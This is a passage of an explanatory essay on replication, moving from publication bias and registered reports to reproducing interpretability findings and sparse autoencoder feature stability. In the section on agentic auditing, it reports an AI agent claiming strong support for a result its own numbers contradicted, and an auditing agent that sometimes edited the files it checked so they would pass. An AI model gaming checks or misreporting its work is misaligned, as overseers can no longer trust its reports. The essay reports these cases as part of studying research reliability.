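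But people outside science use its findings too. The school that is thinking about walks will probably hear of the research from a journalist or an education official, whom Heesen and Bright call "go-betweens". Go-betweens rarely know how a field's journals choose what to print, so they tend to accept the published gap of 2 words without adjusting it. In simulations where the reader has to estimate the size of an effect, someone who ignores publication bias always does worse than someone who corrects for it. In two of the four settings, publishing everything helped readers who ignore the bias at every level of reading effort tested. In the other two, it helped them as long as reading took little effort.

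Heesen and Bright conclude that there is a case for making scientists take on the burden of fuller reporting, even if they would not choose to for their own sake. They deliberately assume that scientists are more skilled than they really are. A real psychologist seldom knows how many failures her colleagues have left unreported, so she too would benefit from fuller reporting.

### Committing before the result is known

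If a journal decides whether to publish a study after seeing the result, the result can sway the decision. With a **registered report**, the journal reviews the question and planned methods, and agrees to publish the study before anyone has collected the data. In the model, failures are then as likely to be published as successes, and the chance of accepting a false claim falls to the value in the last row of the table. Reviewers can also compare the finished paper with the plan, which makes it harder for researchers to swap a disappointing outcome for a better one.

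In **preregistration**, researchers put their hypotheses and planned analyses on public record before the study starts. No journal promises to publish the result, but other people can at least find out that the study took place and ask what happened to it.

Drug trials provide some evidence that rules of this kind help. In 2005, medical journals began to require that trials be registered, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published in agreement with the FDA's findings. So were 7 of the 15 others (47%), compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the average effect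 size by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

The new rules are a likely cause, but the comparison can't prove it. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and the sample is small enough for one company's habits to affect the result. Five of the eight trials that were unpublished or published misleadingly tested the same drug, vilazodone.

Reviewers critiqued the SCORE replication teams' plans in advance, and the teams reported failures about half the time, whereas nine in ten claims in the original papers were statistically significant. Replications and original studies differ in other ways, so the reviewed plans do not explain the whole difference, but it is hard to imagine the same teams publishing so many failures one at a time in ordinary journals.

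Registered reports have drawbacks too. Heesen and Bright worry that journals might give advance agreements more readily to well-known researchers, which would make it harder for junior ones to win grants and jobs. And a researcher discouraged by a disappointing result may still not finish the paper. Nissen and colleagues cite several studies that attribute much of publication bias to authors who never write up their failures. Career incentives probably explain this, since a job talk based mainly on negative findings would, as Nissen and colleagues remark, be very unusual.

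So a researcher also has to commit herself before repeating a study. The psychologist can write down what result would count against her claim, how far it would lower her confidence, and where she will publish it. She can also design the study with someone who expects the opposite result, which is called an **adversarial collaboration**. Both then have to accept the test as fair before either knows whose view the result will favor. This mostly meets Nosek and Errington's criterion, and it requires very little beyond the study itself.

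### The "Gold Standard Science" order

The US government has adopted the principle that failures are worth reporting, at least on paper. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, lists nine qualities that federal agencies should look for in science. The eighth is that it be "accepting of negative results as positive outcomes".

The order does not explain the phrase. Guidance that followed in June from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) says agencies should expect the projects they fund to report all outcomes, including null results, in publications and public databases. It suggests special journal sections or repositories for such results. It also tells agencies to fund replications, support adversarial collaborations and promote preregistration. Agencies had to publish their plans by August 2025 and must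 report every year from 2026. The health department (HHS, 2025) has said it is putting all nine principles into practice.

These measures are sensible, and the models above support them. But the guidance sets no target for how many negative results should be published, and it does little about the incentives that keep researchers from writing them up. It also treats inconclusive null results like conclusive ones. Both should be available to anyone who wants to combine the evidence, but only a conclusive null result is a "positive outcome" in the sense that people can act on it.

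Reactions to the order as a whole were mixed. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Endorses "Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order* welcomed it and blamed the problem partly on a scientific culture that favours positive results. *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science societies, pointed out that scientists had already spent ten years on such reforms.

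The most detailed response came from Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*. The seven signatories, who include Brian Nosek and the editor of *Nature*, belong to a council of the National Academies but wrote as individuals. They share the order's stated aims but warn against applying its tests to one study at a time. Many studies that might each fall short of the standard together provide overwhelming evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The signatories also want critics of a finding to meet the same standard as its supporters.

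Under the order, each agency must put a senior appointee, typically someone chosen by the president, in charge of investigating alleged violations. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and refer employees for discipline, and may consult scientific experts but does not have to. The appointee could use these powers to make inconvenient failures public, or to challenge only the findings that the administration dislikes. Lupia and colleagues ask agencies to guarantee that government scientists can publish "any and all findings". Without that guarantee, an agency could create its own publication bias by selecting results for political convenience instead of statistical significance.

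## Repeating a finding about the inside of a neural network

Repeating the walking study requires new students, because the original ones have already seen the word list. A trained network is a file, so someone who doubts that a particular neuron represents blue can download the same network, feed it the same sentences and get practically the same activations. This makes repetition much easier in interpretability than in psychology, but rerunning the same network on the same sentences tests very little of what an interpretability paper usually claims.

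### Six levels of repetition

Each row of the table changes something different about the original study, and the later rows generally ask more of the finding.

| What changes | If the finding returns | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: someone reruns the code | The code does produce the reported numbers | Files are missing, or the paper misdescribes the experiment |
| The code: someone rewrites it from the description | A bug is an unlikely explanation | One version has an error, or the description leaves something out |
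| The prompts | The finding holds beyond the original sentences | It may hold only for some kinds of text |
| The seed of the analysis tool | The finding does not depend on how the tool started | The tool may have created the pattern, or there may be several equally good descriptions of the network |
| The seed of the network | This kind of training tends to produce the pattern | The first network has the pattern, but training can also produce networks without it |
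| The network's size or architecture | The pattern is more general | The researcher may have found a boundary condition |

Rerunning or rewriting a study's code tests reproducibility. Changing the random seed of the analysis tool tests robustness, because it gives a second reasonable analysis of the same network. In many interpretability studies, that tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate, smaller network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. If a direction disappears when someone retrains the autoencoder with a new seed, the difference must come from the tool, because the network under study hasn't changed.

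New prompts and new networks both provide new data, so they test replicability. The claim determines which one a researcher needs. New sentences are enough to replicate the claim that a certain neuron in GPT-2 Small represents blue, but she needs a second training run to test the claim that training a model like GPT-2 Small produces such a neuron. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an artifact, which is the one network tested, and the procedure that made it. To let people study the procedure, Sellam and colleagues trained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times with different random seeds.

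Failing to replicate a finding in a second network doesn't disprove the claim about the first. A blue neuron in a network that millions of people use may be worth knowing about even if no other network has one.

### Cheap copies and expensive siblings

Trott analysed dozens of networks on a 2022 Mac laptop. Training them took far more computing. *Pythia* gives the time for one training run on A100s, a chip common in AI data centres. A model with 70 million parameters took 510 chip-hours, one with 410 million took 2,540, and one with 12 billion took 72,300. On a single chip, the first run would take three weeks and the last more than eight years.

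At that rate, training nine extra seeds of the 410-million-parameter model takes nearly 23,000 chip-hours. *PolyPythias* stops at that size because the team used its limited computing for more seeds and more saved copies instead of larger models. Training the network again therefore takes far more computing than the other checks. But most of those lighter checks, however often they are repeated, reveal nothing about a sibling, meaning a network that differs only in its seed.

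### Why siblings differ

Networks with many different internal arrangements can predict text about equally well, and some of the differences are trivial. Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads that move information from one position in the text to another. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. Their numbering is arbitrary, so swapping heads 1 and 2, along with their connections, would leave every output the same.

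Other differences do affect the output. *PolyPythias* compared siblings' answers to multiple-choice science questions. The siblings were similarly accurate, but their agreement on individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, that means two siblings gave the same answer about 62% of the time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how closely the predictions of models that differed only in random seed matched during training. The predictions first converged sharply and then diverged. They slowly converged again in larger models, but not in smaller ones. Predictions matched more reliably for frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and words with more content. A neuron for "blue" might therefore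 be less likely to reappear in another model than one for "the", although networks with similar outputs can still differ inside.

A sibling may also be broken. For *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), researchers trained eight siblings, and three turned out badly. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the other five. If a circuit were missing from one of those three, that would be weak evidence against the original finding. The researchers separated the bad networks on quality alone, before calculating how easy any of them was to interpret, because someone who inspects the circuits first can find a reason to discard an inconvenient sibling. Broken networks can also look easy to interpret, so keeping them could produce false successes as well as false failures.

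### The universality hypothesis

The **universality hypothesis** is the idea that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020, in a passage that Trott quotes, that how researchers can study networks depends on how far this is true. If the strongest version is true, they could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for each one in every new model. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year. The truth could also be in between, with some lessons carrying over and others not.

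This gives researchers a good reason to find out whether universality holds, whatever the answer. If they wrongly assume it does, they will waste effort applying earlier findings to new networks, and if they wrongly reject it, they will keep working out the same mechanisms from scratch.

Automated tools might make the question less urgent by mapping each new network quickly. Trott replies that people would still need a way to describe how the maps resemble each other. Being able to predict which networks share a mechanism would also be a sign that researchers understand them.

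### What makes two circuits the same

Before anyone can test universality, they have to decide what counts as the same circuit. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two heads that link adjectives to their nouns in Pythia-14M, a network with six layers of four heads. They are heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. Since the numbering is arbitrary, there is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job in a sibling. He proposes five axes along which the finding might still carry over:

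- Function: the heads do the same job, so disabling them changes both networks' behaviour in similar ways.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the network.
- Relations: they connect to other parts in the same way. For example, they might always receive information from a head that attends to the previous word.
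- Configuration: their parameters occupy a similar region in the space of possible values.

Trott thinks that a match in function is probably the only one necessary for two circuits to count as doing the same thing. Different systems often perform the same computation in different ways, as in evolutionary biology. A match on the other axes strengthens the case for calling them the same circuit.

The scheme makes claims more precise, because a circuit can replicate in function but not in position. But it also gives researchers more ways to claim a successful replication. Checking five axes and reporting whichever one matches would be a form of p-hacking, so researchers should state which axis they are testing before seeing the results.

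### Heads that attend to the previous word

Trott tried the scheme on one of the simplest mechanisms in a language model, a head that attends to the previous word. He used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and examined 16 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. He gave each network ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For every head, he calculated the average share of attention that went from each token (a word or piece of a word) to the token just before it. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1. The heads behaved much the same on all ten stories.

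The heads developed similarly in every network. In each one, the highest score any head reached began to rise sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training text. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all the networks and checkpoints. The average correlation between two networks' curves was 0.99 for siblings and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. In larger networks, these heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores. Networks of different sizes also matched each other more closely when both were large, which fits the idea that better models converge on similar solutions.

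The position of the heads was less consistent. Among the 14-million-parameter siblings, the heads tended to appear in layer 3 or 4. Across model sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) also reports that siblings learned to interpret ambiguous words on a similar schedule, but that the most important heads were in different layers.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two scores that start low and climb at roughly the same time will correlate strongly. The early checkpoints are also too far apart to show small differences in timing, since each comes at about twice the step of the one before (step 512 is followed by step 1,000). The results for position had also failed a robustness check before anyone tried to replicate them. When Trott scored the heads differently, by comparing attention to the previous token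 with attention to the current one, the positional results changed, though the developmental ones held.

He also measured only where the heads attend and did not disable any to see what the networks lost. So the study shows that sibling networks develop heads that behave alike at about the same time, but leaves open whether those heads do the same job. He acknowledges that such simple heads are an easy case, and argues that findings should generalise here if they generalise anywhere.

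### Are there enough siblings to study?

Most language models come with one seed and no checkpoints, which makes it hard to test whether findings generalise. Trott agrees that this is a serious problem, and adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and researchers build them for their own purposes. The question still matters, and researchers can already study it using Pythia and OLMo 2, another open family with public checkpoints. A study of position doesn't need checkpoints.

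Other open model families also include siblings. *DataDecide* (2025) provides models trained on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters, with different seeds. The Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* belongs to Delphi, an open suite inspired by Pythia. *Meta Models* (2026) lists three Delphi seeds at each of two larger training budgets, 10²¹ and 10²² arithmetic operations. The 10²² budget is about 13 times that of a 410-million-parameter Pythia run, by the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute. Researchers have begun to use these families together, as in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026).

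Three seeds can't show that a circuit is common, though. A circuit that forms in only 37% of training runs still has a 5% chance of appearing in all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Finding it in nine out of nine would be better evidence, since a circuit would have to form in about 72% of runs to have the same 5% chance.

Suppose the blue neuron turns up in three of nine sibling networks. The 95% confidence interval for the share of training runs that produce it is about 7% to 70%. This result disproves the claim that every run produces a blue neuron, provided that the other six networks trained properly and the search would have found the neuron if it was there. The interval is too wide to show whether most runs produce one.

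### Replications that nobody writes up

Even simple checks seem less common than they could be. One researcher, who rewrote other teams' interpretability experiments mainly to build a software library, says that reimplementing code exactly makes it much easier to notice bugs and poor design choices. They suspect that many AI safety papers contain important mistakes that go unnoticed because this kind of checking takes a long time and earns little credit.

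Another researcher repeated a well-known experiment in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave much more widely. The researcher removed every training example that contained a conspicuous command giving all users full access to a file, and the misbehaviour still appeared. The check is useful, but the only report of it was a comment on social media.

These anecdotes don't show how many replications go unreported. But the second replication succeeded, so publication bias in this field may differ from the kind that hid the antidepressant trials. A reader who finds no published replication of a circuit can't tell whether nobody tried, several people tried and failed, or several people succeeded and didn't think the result was worth a paper.

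### Using AI agents to check the work

AI agents can take over some of this work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, which reads an interpretability project's report and code, reruns the experiments and completes a checklist. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They tested it on 30 projects, only ten of them by human researchers. AI agents produced the other 20, half by repeating published studies and half by exploring open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

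More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, which includes whether the conclusions match the results. The first figure is less bad than it sounds, because a project had to fail only one check to be counted, and a check counted as failed if MechEvalAgent marked it as failed in any of three attempts. Some checks were also minor, such as whether the code repeated itself, and human experts agreed with MechEvalAgent on that one only 30–40% of the time.

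Some of the problems were serious. In an AI-generated study of how a network completes acronyms, one measure of the circuit's performance was 0.66 in the report and 0.72 in the rerun. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not disclosed this. Among the human-written projects, one lacked the code for two of the analyses in its paper, and another included a file that would not open.

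Another AI agent tried to repeat a famous study of how GPT-2 Small works out who receives something in a sentence. The agent concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit recovered −4.2% of the network's performance, which is worse than recovering none. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have remembered the published answer from its training data. If so, it would almost certainly have reported success whatever its experiments showed, so its conclusion is not evidence for the original finding.

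Three members of the team checked the projects by hand, one person per project. They agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of the items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and flagged 51 that they had missed. When MechEvalAgent had no access to the code, or wasn't allowed to run it, agreement fell to about 45%. The human checks took an average of 2.2 hours per project. For the human-written projects, they took 3.35 hours, while MechEvalAgent took about an hour. But the people judging the tool had helped create it. In early tests, it also sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

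MechEvalAgent also tests whether a finding carries over to another model, but it needs only one successful example and has up to three tries to find a suitable model or dataset. In some cases it checked only whether the early layers played a similar role, which the human experts considered insufficient. Its results are therefore much better evidence about whether a finding can be reproduced than about whether it carries over to other models.

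Audits across machine learning have found similar problems. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to examine 100 papers. Eighty-seven had released code, but there were only eight papers for which the agent could find the code behind every result it traced. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) describes how SAI, an organisation that one of MechEvalAgent's creators co-founded, tried to rerun the most highly selected papers at ICML, another leading conference. SAI completed 105 reproductions, only eight of which confirmed more than 80% of the paper's claims. The median cost was about $8,900 per paper, so rerunning code is cheap only when the original experiments were small.

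In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a larger effort in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and falsified or contested at least one in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, and other reviewers found that some of the supposed falsifications were wrong.

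## Which sparse autoencoder features return in a second training run

Few research teams can afford to train a language model ten times, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are far cheaper to train, and one team trained 96 on the same network. When only the random seed changes, some features return in almost every run and others in almost none.

### How an SAE works

The neuron that stands for "blue" was a simplification. Many real neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single label is often wrong. The activations at one point in GPT-2 Small are a list of 768 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in 768-dimensional space. An SAE identifies directions in this space instead of relying on individual neurons. It approximates each arrow by adding together a few arrows from a long list it has learned, called its dictionary.

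It does this in two steps:

z = TopK(E x + e)

x̂ = D z + d

Here x is the network's activations. The encoder, E, has one row for each feature, and multiplying a row by x measures how strongly that feature is present. TopK keeps the largest of these numbers, perhaps 64 out of 16,384, and sets the rest to zero to give z. The decoder, D, has one column for each feature, the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. The terms e and d are constants. For the phrase "a blue car", z might contain a large number for a colour feature, another for a vehicle feature, 62 smaller numbers and 16,320 zeros.

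Training adjusts E, e, D and d to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible. An older design, the ReLU SAE, sets only negative strengths to zero, and its training also penalises the sum of the strengths so that most of them become zero. With either design, nobody specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should find. A person or a language model labels the features afterwards by reading the passages that activate them.

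Many researchers hoped that these features were the network's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) quotes a hope that SAEs could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". A complete list might let someone verify that a model will never lie. But this assumes that there is one correct list and that SAEs find it, in which case two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same list.

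### Two SAEs, one network

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on a middle layer of Pythia 160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the starting weights differed, so this was a test of robustness.

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 1 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 1 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They paired the features once by encoder rows and once by decoder columns. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

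A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is much higher than chance would produce in 768 dimensions, where almost all pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. If the second dictionary were random, the closest of its 32,768 directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with any given feature.

By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30%. The feature pairs fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common, so the choice of cutoff doesn't explain the low figures.

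Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of going unmatched each time, only about 1% would miss all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to return. The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and seemed to level off above zero.

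Many of the features found in only one SAE are meaningful, though some are junk. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a description of each feature and then use the description to predict which passages would activate it. Features found in more SAEs scored better on average, but many found in only one also scored well. One such feature activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was right 86.5% of the time. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and activated on fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

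So a convincing label is weak evidence that a feature will return in a second run, and any single SAE misses features that a researcher would find interesting.

### Did earlier studies share a seed?

Earlier studies had found more overlap, with some reporting that SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features. Those SAEs were smaller and used the ReLU design, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU SAEs overlap more than TopK ones. They also found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries or more features active at once, and rose with longer training. The earlier results may well be correct for small ReLU SAEs but not apply to the larger TopK ones that came later.

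Balagansky and colleagues found encouraging matches between features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, a family of Google models. They matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. The shared seed probably inflated the matches, because two SAEs that start with the same directions in the same order can keep some of that resemblance whatever they go on to learn.

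The same problem may have recurred in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The paper gives three examples of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both SAEs' lists (number 2782 in one case, 1507 in the other). With thousands of possible positions, this would be extremely unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same weights. The pair at 2782 has a similarity below 0.2. In the SAE trained on less data, the feature responds to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while in the reference SAE it responds to mathematical formatting. Apart from a loose connection with mathematics, the two features may have little in common except their starting weights.

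If so, the overlap that Ghosh and colleagues report is probably on the high side, even though it is already low. For a design called BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features met the strict definition of a match after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference throughout. They advise checking reproducibility for any claim about an individual feature.

### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

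Two SAEs can show that a feature failed to return once. Estimating how often it returns takes many more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. They took one SAE as the starting point and looked for each of its features in the other 95. A feature counted as present if any decoder direction in the other SAE had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. Its **reappearance probability** is then

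(number of other SAEs that contain it) / 95

If a feature for the phrase "no longer" appears in 93 of the 95 SAEs, its estimated probability is 0.98. If a feature for words that begin with "Tor" appears in three, its estimated probability is 0.03. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if this probability is at least 0.95, which here means appearing in at least 91 SAEs, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means appearing in no more than four.

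About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, and the average reappearance probability was 0.75. These results aren't comparable with the lower figure of 42% on Pythia, because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder to match. The two studies also used different networks, different places within them and different dictionary sizes. As with SCORE's thirteen definitions of success, readers need to know what counted as a match to interpret either rate.

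The stable features also contribute more to the SAE's reconstructions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by deleting features from the SAE. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one to keep the comparison fair. Deleting the stable features still did far more damage, both to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's next-word predictions when the reconstructions replaced its real activations.

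Among reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" also appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Unstable features tend to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Whit", and stable ones to how words function in a sentence. GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone. Human forecasters in SCORE were much less accurate, but GPT-5 had the easier task because it was given labelled examples and every feature was at one extreme of stability or the other.

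With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* offers a possible reason. In a simplified mathematical model, the goal of rebuilding activations from a few features is itself enough to favour different solutions, depending on which features the SAE happens to learn first. If this is the cause, more data would not remove the instability.

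### When the feature fails but the subspace returns

An unstable feature may be missing from the second SAE because that SAE does not capture the part of the activations the feature represents, or because it represents the same part using other directions.

A rectangular room illustrates the second case. We can give a lamp's position with three numbers, its distances along the room's length, width and height. If we tilt all three axes together, keeping them perpendicular to each other, three numbers still give the position exactly. But we can choose the tilt so that no new axis has a cosine above 0.67 with any old one. By the 0.7 rule, none of the three directions has returned, though both sets describe the same room. The room represents a **subspace**, which is everything that can be reached by combining a given set of directions.

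Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They computed the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features and found that these directions accounted for a second SAE's unstable features nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. The unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones. Measured by effective rank, they filled about 59% to 65% of the space, compared with about 80% for the stable features.

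To check that the explanation could work, the researchers built an artificial dataset from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 nearly every time but each of the 20 only about a quarter of the time, though they did recover the plane.

A failure to replicate should be followed up this way. Like Loewi's explanation of the summer frogs, this one led to a new prediction, that the subspaces would match, and they did. The subspace, rather than the individual feature, may therefore be the unit that repeats, at least for features that don't repeat individually.

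In GPT-2, 59% to 65% of the space is 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. A claim about a region that large is much weaker than the original claim about a single direction, and nobody can give the region a label such as "blue". The plane in the artificial dataset took up only 2 of 32 dimensions, so it is a much cleaner example of the mechanism than GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that different choices of axes can produce unstable features, not that every unstable feature arises this way.

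A shared subspace is also little help to someone who wants to edit the network. In the room example, suppose she wants to erase only the lamp's height. She can do this by setting one number to zero if she has the original axes, but changing any of the three numbers on the tilted axes also changes the length and width.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested edits of this kind in two networks that process images, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature using one SAE, removed its matched partner using an SAE with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if

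‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖² ≤ 0.25

which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Across three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of the 2,560 pairs passed. No pair passed when Li matched features with an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random.

In the worst of the three cases, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, but 208 of them failed. Two features can point in similar directions but be active on different parts of an image. No pair below 0.7 passed. Li also tried to imitate each removal with a weighted mixture of all the second SAE's features. In each case, this worked for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of poorly matched pairs.

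These SAEs were of the older, supposedly stable ReLU type, but in the worst case only a fifth of the pairs were close matches. This may be partly because each SAE was trained on just 4,000 images. Even so, choosing the ReLU design may not solve the problem everywhere.

### Better than a random dictionary?

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would produce. With thousands of features to choose from, even a random dictionary contains one that points in roughly the same direction as the feature being matched, and this effect is stronger in smaller networks. The chance level is about 0.15 for 32,768 features in 768 dimensions. It works out to about 0.30 in Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, which studies a small 128-dimensional network trained on arithmetic. A score of 0.30 would therefore be twice the chance level in the first network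 but no better than chance in the second.

Liu found that the SAEs' reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data). The similarity between SAEs trained with different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level. Stopping when the error levelled off would have produced good reconstructions but a dictionary that other training runs would hardly reproduce.

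*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar result for SAEs trained with limited compute. Their reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds was within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. Longer training made the feature directions more similar, but agreement on when features were active and what they did lagged behind. The paper recommends that benchmarks report reconstruction together with similarity relative to chance, agreement on new activations and some test of usefulness.

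Tests of usefulness are also insufficient on their own, because an SAE can evidently score well on them without having learned the directions that people then interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder keeps its random starting weights. When a simple classifier had to recognise a concept from five features, the partly random SAEs did only 3% to 8% worse.

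### Reporting consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want every SAE study to report how consistent its features are from run to run. Their main argument is practical. Labelling thousands of features takes a lot of effort, and if the features change with each training run, the labels have to be made again. They propose a score called PW-MCC, which is the average cosine between matched decoder directions, ignoring sign:

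PW-MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over one-to-one pairings

where a and b are the features of the two SAEs and n is the number in each. For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M they reached 0.80, and they conclude that high consistency is attainable.

The 0.80 is the average cosine across pairs, not the share of features that the two runs have in common. If half of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the score would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass the 0.7 rule. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest score, which tends to inflate the result. Their SAEs were half the size of those that Paulo and Belrose trained on the same model, and smaller SAEs overlap more. So the two papers disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest.

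In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, Song and colleagues group features by how often they are active. The average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common. For someone worried about a rare but dangerous behaviour, the low figure for rare features matters more than the overall average. Matched features with similar directions also had similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of the descriptions 8.3 out of 10 when the cosine was above 0.58, and 1.7 when it was near 0.1.

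The papers disagree on whether TopK SAEs are more consistent than standard ReLU ones. Song and colleagues find that they are, while Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, find the reverse. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many features that were rarely active, which lowered their average, so the settings may explain some of the difference. The preprint also attributes the 30% overlap to standard SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose measured it on TopK ones.

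### Designing a more stable SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. The JumpReLU design learns a separate threshold for each feature.

| Design | Features active at once | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
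| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

SAEs with more stable features are mostly less accurate. The ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features but reconstructs the activations worst. JumpReLU has a third as many unstable features as TopK at the same accuracy, though it uses more features at a time to achieve this.

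Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a stricter standard. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs, given unlimited data, would produce both almost the same dictionary of feature directions and almost the same feature strengths for each input, apart from the features' order and sign. They require both because they prove that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs can have identical directions and equally good reconstructions but use different features for the same input.

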